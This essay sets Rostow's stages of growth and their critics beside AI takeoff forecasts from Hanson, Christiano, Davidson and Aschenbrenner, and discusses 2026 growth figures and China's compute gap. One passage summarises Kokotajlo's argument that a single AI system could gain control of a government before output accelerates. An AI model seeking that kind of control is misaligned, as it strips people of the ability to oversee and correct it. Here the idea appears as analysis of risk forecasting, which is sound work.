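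Rostow wanted his order to be causal. In *The Five Stages-of-Growth*, the summary chapter of his book, Rostow (1960) says that the stages are "not merely descriptive" and have "an inner logic and continuity". Yet he had written a year earlier that his view of human motives did not yield "rigid, inevitable stages of history". His logic was that new industries take over as the leading sectors when older ones slow down. In *W.W. Rostow's Theory of Economic Growth*, a thesis that applied the stages to Canada, Finch (1965) points out that this cannot fix the boundaries between stages. Leading industries replace one another more often than Rostow's stages change, so he needed some other reason to start a new stage at one replacement and not at the next.

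### Preconditions that came late

Rostow made his clearest causal claims about the preconditions. In the 1959 article, he argued that industry generally needed better transport, more productive farms to feed the growing towns, and more imports of machinery and materials that the country could not yet make. If industry could not grow without these changes, they should have come before industrial growth.

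In a 1961 review, the economic historian H. J. Habakkuk checked when changes in transport and farming happened relative to take-off. In England, the main changes happened during the acceleration of growth. In Russia, the relevant changes in farming came late in the decade after take-off began, and in China they were under way midway through the period Rostow had assigned to take-off. Habakkuk concluded that in many cases these changes were "part of the acceleration which needs to be explained".

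Rostow had left room for a reply by writing in his article that "prior and concurrent developments" allow an industrial surge to last, which fits all three of Habakkuk's cases. But if the preconditions can arrive during take-off, they are not a separate stage. Industry may need a railway, but not before it starts growing, since its growth can create the traffic that makes a railway worth building.

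The same difficulty affects the political preconditions. Rostow held that an effective national state was almost always necessary before take-off. Everett Hagen, his former colleague, thought the historical record showed governments and institutions gradually becoming more favourable as people in new kinds of business gained success and power. On that view, growth partly produced the institutions that Rostow treated as preconditions for it.

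Finch describes another way to protect the preconditions from dates that don't fit the sequence, which is to count them as complete only if lasting growth follows. No country could then break the sequence, because any country whose growth faded would be judged not to have been ready. The order would be true by definition and useless for forecasting. Rostow came close to this with Turkey. He dated its take-off to 1937, but Habakkuk noticed a footnote, written more than twenty years after that date, in which Rostow said it remained to be seen whether the country had succeeded.

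### Exceptions in Rostow's own account

Some of Rostow's own examples skipped the first of his five stages, traditional society. He described the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as "born free" of it because they derived mainly from a Britain that was already modernizing. This weakens the theory only slightly, since a country doesn't need to have been traditional to build an industry.

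Canada is harder to fit into a single sequence. According to Finch, Rostow's dates imply that Canada entered the age of high mass-consumption 25 years before its economy reached maturity. Rostow had written that a society could choose mass consumption once it had both mature technology and a high enough income, but Canada seems to have done so with only the income.

Goran Ohlin, an economist who reviewed the book, suggested a simpler explanation for the timing of mass consumption. He thought Western Europeans did not follow Americans into it in the 1920s largely because their incomes were half as high or less. Britain fits this explanation well, since Rostow considered it mature but still relatively poor in 1850, and it began to enter mass consumption only in the 1930s. If income decides when people buy cars, the last two stages are separate developments that can happen in either order.

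Rostow's sequence also depends on whether it is applied to nations or regions. He judged the United States mature by 1900 although, in his view, the South did not take off until the 1930s. He called Canada mature in 1950 while Quebec still lagged. A national average can appear to follow the sequence even when regions within the country are two stages apart.

Rostow found a gap of about sixty years between the start of take-off and maturity, which he could not explain. France is an exception. On his dates, the gap is about 80 years there, compared with 54 in Canada and 67 in Britain. The economist A. K. Cairncross asked what checkable criteria Rostow had used to set his dates. Without criteria that other historians can check, nobody can tell how much of the regularity comes from the countries and how much from Rostow's judgement.

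### Countries that stalled

Cairncross also asked whether a country could slip back into the preconditions stage after a failed take-off, take off more than once, or "keep fluttering as if it were about to take-off". Later research suggests that it could. Fewer than half the take-offs that Aizenman and Spiegel counted lasted eight years, and their method allowed one country to have several.

Rostow did explain why some countries took a long time to take off. He argued that newly independent governments were tempted to spend their energy on foreign quarrels or on defeating regional rivals, which left little for the economy. He said much less about why some countries began to grow and then stopped. Atkinson's proposal for a sixth stage, published by the think tank ITIF, allows for decline and places Britain, Canada and Australia in a stage of "Bloated Decline". But it adds a step after mass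 consumption, and Cairncross was asking about countries that never got near mass consumption.

In his 1965 review, Albert Fishlow objected that Rostow's orderly path excluded many of the most interesting cases, the economies that had got far into the transition but failed to complete it. He had several Latin American countries in mind. P. T. Bauer and Charles Wilson also complained that Rostow's account of what happens after take-off dealt only with success stories.

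Leaving out the failures makes a sequence look much more reliable than it is. Suppose 12 countries became rich, all after building railways and founding banks. A historian who studied only those 12 might conclude that railways and banks lead to wealth. But if another 24 countries had also built railways and founded banks and stayed poor, a country with both would have only a one in three chance of becoming rich. Studying the 12 successes in more detail would not reveal this. The omission is especially serious for a forecaster, who usually looks at a country partway through the sequence and does not know which group it will join.

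Andre Gunder Frank, an economist in Montreal, raised the more radical objection that no existing country resembled Rostow's traditional society, because the poor countries had been dealing with the rich ones for centuries. He thought Rostow had ignored that history and looked only at conditions inside each country.

This is not quite fair to Rostow, who thought that most countries began to modernize because a more advanced power had intruded on them. But he treated intrusion mainly as a spur, writing that traditional societies would have modernized much more slowly without the humiliation it caused. He gave less attention to how a colonial power might hold a country back. Frank went too far when he dismissed Rostow's last two stages as utopian for poor countries. Hong Kong and Singapore, both once British colonies, have since become rich.

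Frank's criticism also raises a problem of method, because national histories affect one another and so are not independent, as the trials of an experiment should be. Gerald Meier, a development economist at Stanford, noted that the early industrial countries started out richer than most of the world, while the poor countries of the 1960s were starting far behind. Britain's history may therefore be a poor guide for a country that has to compete with Britain.

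### Gerschenkron's substitutes

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron built a theory around this difference between leaders and latecomers. *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (Gerschenkron, 1962) starts from Marx's claim that advanced countries show backward ones their future. Gerschenkron accepted that this was broadly true, since Germany had followed England's earlier path. But he thought that a country's path also depended on how far behind it was when it began to industrialize.

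Fishlow (2003), reviewing Gerschenkron's *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, explains the book's theory. People in a backward country can see what others have achieved, and the contrast with their own stagnation creates political pressure, which leads them to set up new institutions that supply what the country lacks. England industrialized through the market. Germany was short of capital for industry, and large banks provided it. Russia was further behind, so the state had to take a larger and more direct part.

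A latecomer, whether a country or an AI developer, can also borrow what the leader has worked out. Gerschenkron expected the most backward countries to rely most on borrowed technology and to grow fastest once they started. He also expected them to build larger factories, favor machinery and materials over consumer goods, and hold down consumption more harshly to pay for this. He thought their farmers would be less able to buy what industry produced.

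Gerschenkron's theory therefore predicts how countries will differ. Germany's reliance on banks supports his theory but is hard to reconcile with a single sequence. In his account, industry still needs capital, as Rostow argued, but a country can begin to industrialize without a large class of private savers if a bank or a ministry can raise the money.

Allowing for substitutes again risks making the order true by definition. If a historian can call anything a successful country had a substitute for what it lacked, no country could count against the theory. Gerschenkron's version is testable because it claims that the kind of substitute depends on how backward the country was. That claim was also one of the hardest to check. Good (1973), in *Backwardness and the Role of Banking*, notes that Steven Barsby had tested three of Gerschenkron's more easily testable propositions but left out the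 role of institutions.

Gerschenkron's theory also handles failures poorly. He treated Austria's industrialization as a failure, but Fishlow observes that he did not make failure central to the theory. Fishlow also thought that Gerschenkron paid too little attention to the groups competing for control of the state. A government strong enough to replace missing banks could also use its power to enrich its friends, and we cannot predict from backwardness alone which it will do.

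### Stages measured against the leader

*The Stages of Economic Growth Revisited, Part 1* (Costa, Kehoe and Raveendranathan, 2016) proposes a new set of stages that includes rules for failure. It compares each country's income per working-age person with that of the world's economic leader, which was Britain in the nineteenth century and has been the United States since 1901.

| Stage | How a country enters | How it fails |
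|---|---|---|
| Malthusian trap | The starting point: growth has never averaged 1% a year for 25 years | – |
| Taking off | Growth averages at least 1% a year for 25 years | Growth averages less than 1% for 25 years |
| Catching up | Income stays above 35% of the leader's for at least 15 years | Income stays below 35% for more than 15 years |
| Joining the leader | Income stays above 65% of the leader's for at least 15 years | Income stays below 65% for more than 15 years |

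The 1% threshold comes from Britain's growth between 1823 and 1848. Costa and colleagues drop Rostow's preconditions stage because they think take-off has become easier as the leading country has grown richer and poor countries have had more to copy. In 1960, more than half the world's people lived in countries still in the Malthusian trap (where population growth roughly cancels out economic growth). By 2010, seven countries were still in it, with under 2% of the world's people.

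Catching up has been harder. The share of people living in countries that had at least reached that stage fell slightly, from about 21% to 19%. This understates progress, because 13 more countries and a group of small Caribbean ones had reached the top two stages, but population grew more slowly in rich countries than in poor ones.

*The Stages of Economic Growth Revisited, Part 2* (Costa, Kehoe and Raveendranathan, 2016) attributes the difficulty to institutions. A country with bad institutions can still grow quickly by copying, but only up to a limit. Japan's income levelled off at about 27% of the American figure between 1900 and 1930. After the reforms of the American occupation, it climbed to 80% by 1991, then settled at about 77%. Mexico reached the catching-up stage around 1900 and again in the 1970s, but dropped out of it both times.

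Mexico also helps to answer Cairncross's question about falling back. When its growth failed, people did not return to the countryside in large numbers, so the country lost its place in the ranking without becoming the kind of society it had been before. Education is a partial exception, since countries that fail at a stage do lose some ground in education.

The new stages easily meet Kuznets's demand for testable marks, but measuring a country's income relative to the leader's can mislead. If a country with 40% of the leader's income grows by 1% a year while the leader grows by 2%, it will have dropped below the 35% line after 14 years, although its people will be 15% richer. Averages over 25 years can also mislead. China counts as taking off in 1966 because its growth since 1941 had averaged more than 1% a year, even though that period included the Second World War, a civil war and the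 disastrous Great Leap Forward.

Part of the new sequence is also true by definition. A country cannot stay above 65% of the leader's income for 15 years without also staying above 35%, so no country could join the leader without catching up first. The causal claim that countries need reforms to move up is harder to test. In 2010 China ranked better than Mexico for perceived corruption but worse for ease of doing business. Costa and colleagues suggest that such barriers had not yet slowed China because its income was only 24% of the American level, too low for the catching-up stage. They predicted that without major reform China would soon reach its limit, if it had not already. That prediction can be checked, though "soon" is imprecise.

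### What the stages still do well

Costa and colleagues kept the one idea of Rostow's that they consider most important, which is that different policies help a country grow at different stages. This can be true even if countries do not all take the same route. A country that has grown rich by copying foreign factories may need quite different policies once there is less left to copy, whatever the order of its earlier steps.

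Some of Rostow's early readers also defended the sequence, within limits. S. G. Checkland, of the University of Glasgow, thought the seven leading industrial nations since the late eighteenth century, including Japan and Russia, had roughly followed it. He valued the stages as a memory aid for arranging historical facts. The historian Henri Baudet accepted Rostow's main argument for Western countries but thought it was a mistake to extend Britain's experience to the whole world. Finch called the stages "a profound half-truth" and thought only a series of studies of individual countries could test them properly.

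Habakkuk admired some of Rostow's pages, including those on colonialism, and granted that Rostow may have reached his insights by working out the stages. But he pointed out that almost any system, even an arbitrary one, will produce new ideas by making people group facts in unfamiliar ways. He thought a better test of a system was whether it made the past easier to understand and the future easier to predict, and he judged that Rostow's system did neither. Even Checkland, who was more sympathetic, found the theory almost no help with timing, since it didn't indicate how fast a country would move from one stage to the next.

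## World output as the measure of AI takeoff

Some AI forecasters try to time takeoff using only a long series of world output figures and a rule for deciding when growth has moved to a new rate. Rostow also looked at investment, leading industries and institutions.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, sees history as a few long periods of steady growth, each far faster than the last. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. The version he revised in May 2000 has three such periods, which he calls modes:

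| Mode | Time for output to double | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 145 times |

There was no human economy before hunting, so Hanson measured the first speed-up against the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. His forecast is therefore based on two transitions in world output and one from the fossil record.

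Hanson assumed that the next speed-up would resemble one of these three. World output would then double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Even at the slowest rate, it would grow nearly seven-million-fold in a year. He thought the change likely within a century, but his methods for dating it gave years from 1976 to 2120, and two of the dates had already passed when he revised the paper.

The three doubling times agree closely, but only on the curve Hanson preferred, which lets one mode give way to the next either suddenly or gradually. When he instead added the modes together, he needed four, and the last two had doubling times of 58 and 15 years. On that curve, the next doubling time could be anything from under three weeks to four years. The two curves fit the past almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%. In an earlier message, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), he had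 put the next doubling time between one month and four years.

Hanson also fitted both curves to only the figures up to 1900, to see how well they would have predicted the twentieth century. The simple sum gave 35-fold growth, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred curve gave only 22-fold. Both have been too high since. For 2000 to 2019, the sum implies about 2.4-fold growth and the preferred curve about 2.7-fold, but output only doubled, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020).

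The early figures are also weak. Nobody recorded output for most of this period, so economists estimate it from population, assuming that people lived close to subsistence. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson conceded that the data on the hunting and early farming eras are "pretty poor". He also expected the transition to farming to have been about as smooth as the one to industry, although his paper had found the first sharp and the second gradual. Two transitions are too few to show which kind is typical. A commenter on *does economic history point toward a singularity* criticizes Hanson's paper and most of this literature for not systematically measuring how well their curves fit.

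David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, modelled the same history without separate modes. In his model, growth becomes about 46% faster each time output doubles, so the next doubling takes about a third less time. If this continues, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, and in Roodman's median projection output becomes infinite in 2047. He reads this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, not as a literal forecast. He thinks output could rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse.

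On Roodman's graph, the agricultural and industrial revolutions are small deviations from a nearly straight line. Hanson's modes therefore face the objection Kuznets raised against Rostow's stages, that the boundaries between them may not be real. But smooth curves have a poor forecasting record too. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues used one to predict that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. When Hanson fitted a similar curve to his own data, it reached infinity in 2004.

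Hanson's account of how a new growth mode begins may be more useful than his dates. He suggests that a new mode starts as a small part of the old economy, already growing at about the rate the whole economy will later reach. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. This growth would not have been visible in the output figures of the time. The idea resembles Rostow's leading sectors and is just as hard to use for forecasting because, as Hanson acknowledges, fast-growing activities almost always slow down before they transform the economy.

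### Christiano's two doublings

In 2018, Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years, growing by about 19% a year, before it first doubles in a single year. This definition does not depend on finding a pattern in the distant past. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a weaker version of any powerful AI should be easier to build and almost as useful. The world economy would then grow by, say, 50% a year before it grew by 100%.

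Planners treated Rostow's 10% investment rate as a cause of growth. Christiano's thresholds only classify what happens, so they can't be wrong about causes in the same way, but they can still give very different events the same label.

*Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (AI Impacts, 2020) applies the same ratio to history. It looks for times when world output doubled without having first doubled over a period up to four times as long. It finds only two, both before 3000 BC, when the data are thinnest. By this standard the Industrial Revolution was slow. A slow AI takeoff need not be mild, since doubling output in four years takes growth of 19% a year, about five times the world's average rate between 2000 and 2019.

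AI can also improve gradually and still produce a fast takeoff by this definition. According to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, AI might hardly affect output until it was nearly able to transform the economy. Christiano replied with an example in which AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the previous four years, AI output has grown from almost nothing to match human output, which nearly doubles the total, and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling.

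That takeoff barely counts as slow. If AI output quadrupled and human output grew by 3% each year, total output would rise by only about two-thirds in the four years before the one-year doubling, so the takeoff would be fast. The classification depends heavily on whether AI output grows by slightly more or less than a factor of three each year.

Christiano thought that AI output was already growing faster than that. He expected the growth to slow, partly because AI would still need complementary human work and partly because computers would be scarce. Even so, he raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, with nearly all of it in scenarios close to the boundary between fast and slow. He added that some measures of output would probably show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending on how they valued research done by AI.

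### Kokotajlo's argument against GDP

Daniel Kokotajlo, the corresponding author of the AI Impacts study, argued in 2020 that forecasters rely too much on world output. The argument of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* has four steps:

1. A forecast of AI risk should aim at the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce that risk.
2. Faster growth and the point of no return would both result from advances in AI, but perhaps from different abilities.
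3. Each would follow the relevant abilities after a delay, and the two delays could differ by years.
4. So unless the abilities and delays happen to match, output is a poor guide to when the point of no return will come.

This argument works whether the point of no return or faster world economic growth comes first, but Kokotajlo thought the point of no return probably would. To speed up the whole world economy, companies would have to design products, build factories and win customers from established rivals, and they would need AI cheaper than human workers. A single system might be enough to gain control of a government, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. A country in a cold war might also keep its best AI off the market, so that AI would add little to measured output.

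Output can understate a change even after people adopt the technology. Suppose AI makes $50 worth of the goods in a $100 basket ten times cheaper and leaves the other prices unchanged. The basket now costs $55, so the same money buys 82% more baskets. If AI makes those goods 10,000 times cheaper instead, the basket costs just over $50, and the same money buys about 100% more. Making half the basket a further thousand times cheaper therefore adds little to output measured this way.

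Kokotajlo's historical example was European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output had barely begun to accelerate. A commenter replied that growth in Europe was already unusual. Britain's population had grown by about 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, compared with 0.14% over the previous five centuries, a rate that was itself fast by earlier standards. Someone watching the leading country might have noticed the change in time. Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the most advanced countries was a better measure than world output, and decided that the example supported his argument less than he had thought.

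Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. He thought companies could develop and deploy AI products much faster than earlier products, and so raise output in the months or years before much better AI arrived. He and Kokotajlo mainly disagree about whether businesses can adopt each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Experience with the steam engine, the dynamo and the computer supports Kokotajlo's view, because businesses had to reorganize at some cost before these inventions raised productivity much. But a capable AI might be able to plan the reorganization, which none of those machines could do.

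Output is still a good measure for some purposes. Hanson used it because it counts everything people produce at market prices, and so reflects how well they can get the things they value. A measure of whether AI has raised living standards should reflect delays in adoption, because an invention such as a new drug doesn't help people until they can use it. But output per head is an average, so it can rise while most people's pay falls.

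### American growth in 2026

American growth picked up in the third quarter of 2026. GDP rose at an annual rate of 4.3%, up from 2.2% in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. If these rates continued, output would still take many years to double:

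| Measure | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| US output per hour, year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 33 years |
| World output, 2000–2019 | 3.7% | 19 years |
| US GDP, third quarter of 2026 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Christiano's four-year doubling | 19% | 4 years |
| Christiano's one-year doubling | 100% | 1 year |
| Slowest next mode on Hanson's preferred curve | nearly seven-million-fold | 2.3 weeks |

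The American figures cover one country, while Christiano's thresholds apply to the world. They also cover only one quarter, which is a very short period. GDP rose by about 1.1% in those three months, equivalent to an annual rate of 4.3%. Since the start of 2025, such rates have ranged from 0.1% to 4.3% (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"*, cites an estimate of 2.9% for the following quarter. Productivity growth also looks better over one quarter than over a year, with an annual rate of 3.6% in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

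Much of the growth came from building AI, which is different from AI making the rest of the economy more productive. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone later finds its AI useful. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4%, according to the first official estimate. Consumer spending also grew strongly, while imports of computer chips held back GDP growth and data centres crowded out home building.

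Growth of 4.3% is therefore not a sign that takeoff has begun, but growth far below 19% is only weak evidence that AI is improving slowly. In Christiano's example, AI adds less than one percentage point to growth in the fifth year before the economy begins a one-year doubling. The Bureau of Economic Analysis revised its initial third-quarter figure of 3.4% by about that much.

Hanson's own example allows even less warning. He imagined a new growth mode that first became noticeable in 2041, when it raised the growth rate by 6%, for example from 4% to 4.24%. If nothing slowed it down, by 2047 world output would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Anyone relying on GDP would have less than six years' notice, and would probably mistake the first sign for an ordinary fluctuation.

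## Training compute as the measure

Forecasters can get earlier warning from the computation used to train AI models than from GDP. Developers have to buy chips and build data centres before they can train a model, so this input shows up well before its effects on the economy. However, it is hard to predict how much ability a given amount of computation will produce.

### Effective compute

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. To allow for this, forecasters use effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods relative to a base year. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, splits it into three parts:

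effective compute = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Suppose a developer spends $10 million on training a model in the base year and $30 million on training another a few years later. If chips now do twice as much work per dollar, training the second model uses six times as much computation. If better methods have also halved the computation needed for a given result, the second model's effective compute is 12 times that of the first.

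Nobody can observe software efficiency directly, but a company can estimate how much it has improved by training a new model, calculating how much computation last year's methods would have needed to match it, and dividing that by the amount it used. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and the new model took 3 × 10²⁵, so efficiency rose about threefold.

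Effective compute is partly circular as an explanation of models' ability, because forecasters calculate it from how well models perform. The Harrod-Domar formula had a similar flaw. Forecasters who use effective compute have to assume that the same amount will keep producing the same level of ability.

### Davidson's 20% to 100%

In a 2023 Open Philanthropy report, Tom Davidson measured takeoff as the time from AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them. He estimated how much more effective compute the more capable AI would need, then how fast effective compute would grow.

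Davidson's best guess was that AI would need 10³² FLOP with 2020 methods to perform 20% of tasks and 10³⁶ to perform all of them, a 10,000-fold gap. The evidence for the size of this gap was thin. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might cover the gap, which would make it about 90,000-fold. He also reasoned from brain size that if a 10% larger brain adds about 5 IQ points, a tenfold larger one would add about 120, which suggested a gap of only about 100-fold. He considered anything from tenfold to 100-million-fold plausible.

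With effective compute growing about threefold a year, crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes eight years. A more detailed model with more bottlenecks gave about 12 years. Letting AI speed up research and the economy reduced this to five years. Varying all the inputs gave a median of three years, with a one in ten chance each of less than ten months and more than 12 years.

Davidson specified starting conditions, rules and parameters, as Robert Solow had asked Rostow to do in 1960. Readers can adjust the numbers in an online version and see how the results change. The weakest part is the link from compute to ability, which Davidson assumed was smooth and fixed. He also left out training data and delays in putting AI to use, and called his 20% starting point "fairly arbitrary".

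### Aschenbrenner's school levels

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a simpler forecast in 2024. Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI* matches OpenAI's models to stages of schooling and extends the trend:

| Model | Computation used in training | Comparable human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 4 × 10²¹ FLOP | Preschooler |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | Elementary school pupil |
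| GPT-4 (2023) | 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Smart high school student |
| Forecast for the end of 2027 | About 100,000 times GPT-4's effective compute | Expert who can do a remote job |

Aschenbrenner expected computation and software efficiency each to grow about 3.2-fold a year, or half an order of magnitude. Together they would multiply effective compute by 10,000 in four years. His best guess, a 100,000-fold increase, required something extra, such as a training cluster costing $100 billion or more, which he considered plausible.

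The forecast assumes that a similar multiple of effective compute will produce a similar jump in ability. GPT-2 to GPT-4 is only one such jump, and the gaps between a preschooler, a high school student and an expert are hard to measure. A critique in Lawfare called the high school comparison the argument's first "leap of faith".

Aschenbrenner also expected large gains from "unhobbling", his term for giving a model tools, time to reason and further training so that it can use abilities it already has. METR, an organization that tests AI models, found that GPT-4 in its basic form completed 5% of a set of tasks. The version OpenAI released completed 20%, and later improvements raised this to nearly 40%. All three used the same basic model, so a forecast based only on the computation used to train it would have missed a nearly eightfold increase in the share of tasks completed.

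### The record since 2023

Training compute has grown at least as fast as Aschenbrenner expected. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) takes that rate, equivalent to 5.3-fold growth a year, from Stanford's 2025 AI Index. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This spending covers running models for customers as well as training them.

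Davidson's assumptions were too low. He expected that once investors recognized AI's potential, spending on AI chips and the computation each dollar buys would both double every three years. The computing power of the chips sold each year would then grow fourfold in three years. It has been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a rate of nearly 16-fold every three years, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

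If training compute grows 5.3-fold a year and efficiency threefold, a rate several estimates support, effective compute grows about 16-fold a year. At that rate, it would cross Davidson's 10,000-fold gap in a little over three years without any help from AI, compared with the 8 to 12 years he calculated. This also suggests that the model's median date of 2043 for AI that can do all cognitive tasks is too late, unless such AI needs much more compute than he guessed.

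Progress in AI's abilities is harder to compare with either forecast. As Aschenbrenner predicted, chatbots have become agents that carry out long tasks. In a test described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a model called GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser by itself, for about $1,000 each. But he expected unhobbling to produce agents, so their arrival does not confirm his link between compute and school levels. His forecast that AI will be able to do practically all remote work has another year to come true. Davidson's takeoff is hard to date because, as he acknowledged, the share of tasks AI can perform is hard to measure.

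### China's compute gap

Another of Aschenbrenner's predictions has fared worse. He expected open-source developers to find it much harder to compete as the leading companies kept their methods secret. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, is open-weight, so anyone can download it. DW reported in July 2026 that Kimi K3, also Chinese, rivals Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on key benchmarks with far less computing power. The best Chinese models now trail the American leaders by months.

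Chinese developers have much less computing power. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of one of China's largest data centres in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They used satellite images of the site's cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They concluded that the site had the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

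A developer at Horinger would need methods about 14 times as efficient to match one at Colossus 2 with the same training time. How long that takes depends on which estimate of software progress is right:

| Estimate | Gain per year | Time for a 14-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach: training methods, with data and model size held fixed | 1.6-fold | 5.6 years |
| *The Price of Progress*: cost of running open models, after removing cheaper hardware | 3-fold | 2.4 years |
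| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic: a guess from 2025 | 4-fold | 1.9 years |
| Davidson: rumours from AI companies | 10-fold | 1.1 years |
| MIRI: computation needed to match an ability that others have already reached | 60-fold | 8 months |

The middle estimates have the most support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares Amodei's guess with *The Price of Progress* (2025) and with an Epoch AI finding that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. All three imply efficiency gains of roughly three- to fourfold a year. At threefold a year, efficiency gains alone would take almost two and a half years to close the gap, even if the leader made no further progress.

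The lowest figure is more recent and comes from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. The highest comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It is the closest to what a latecomer needs to know, but it depends on subjective weights for different levels of ability. Comments on the MIRI paper give a gain of 16- to 26-fold for three ability levels that some of the most unusual models don't affect.

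A latecomer with less computing power may also gain less from the same discovery. Earlier research had estimated that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small amounts of computation, or at most 1.5-fold a year. Many of the best methods help large models much more than small ones. The software term in the formula therefore depends on how much computation a developer has, so a forecaster cannot simply hold one fixed while changing the other. Harvey Leibenstein found a similar problem when he showed that the capital-output ratio varied with growth.

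The calculation so far also assumes that the latecomer's computing power stays the same. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If Chinese developers' training compute grows at that rate and their efficiency improves threefold a year, their effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They would then reach the leader's present level in about 14 months. On these assumptions, a lag of several months is shorter than the gap in computing power implies, but not drastically shorter.

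### One site is not one model

The 14-fold figure compares the chips at two sites, not the computation used to train two models. Horinger probably serves many customers, who use it to run models as well as train them. Its capacity is also uncertain. Cottier and Bye's 90% range, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, would put the gap between 8- and 32-fold.

Chinese developers also have other chips. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, they prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that they are remotely using about a million H100-equivalents in foreign data centres this year. That is more than 12 times Horinger's capacity and nearly as much as Colossus 2's.

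Other comparisons between the two countries give very different gaps:

| Comparison | American lead | Time to offset it at a threefold efficiency gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| Power capacity of all data centres, 2026 | 2.3-fold | 9 months |
| AI computing power delivered since 2022 | 7-fold | 1.8 years |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | 14-fold | 2.4 years |
| Computing power of the chips Nvidia and Huawei produce | 25-fold | 2.9 years |

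The first row uses figures from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) and includes data centres that do no AI work. The second comes from Bogaart and her colleagues at Epoch AI. The last, from *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), leaves out all the Nvidia chips that Chinese developers use. Forecasters most need to know how much computation went into training each country's best model, and none of the rows measures this.

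### Learning from the leader's models

Gerschenkron expected latecomers to borrow technology, and AI developers can borrow from a rival's finished model. In distillation, developers train a "student" model, usually a smaller one, on answers or demonstrations from a strong "teacher" model. They pay for each answer once and can reuse it.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. Reuters found that using US models to train Chinese ones had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. An earlier Reuters review, in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap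 US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), also found the practice in military research.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents show that many developers use distillation, but not how much worse their models would be without it. Reuters also noted that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

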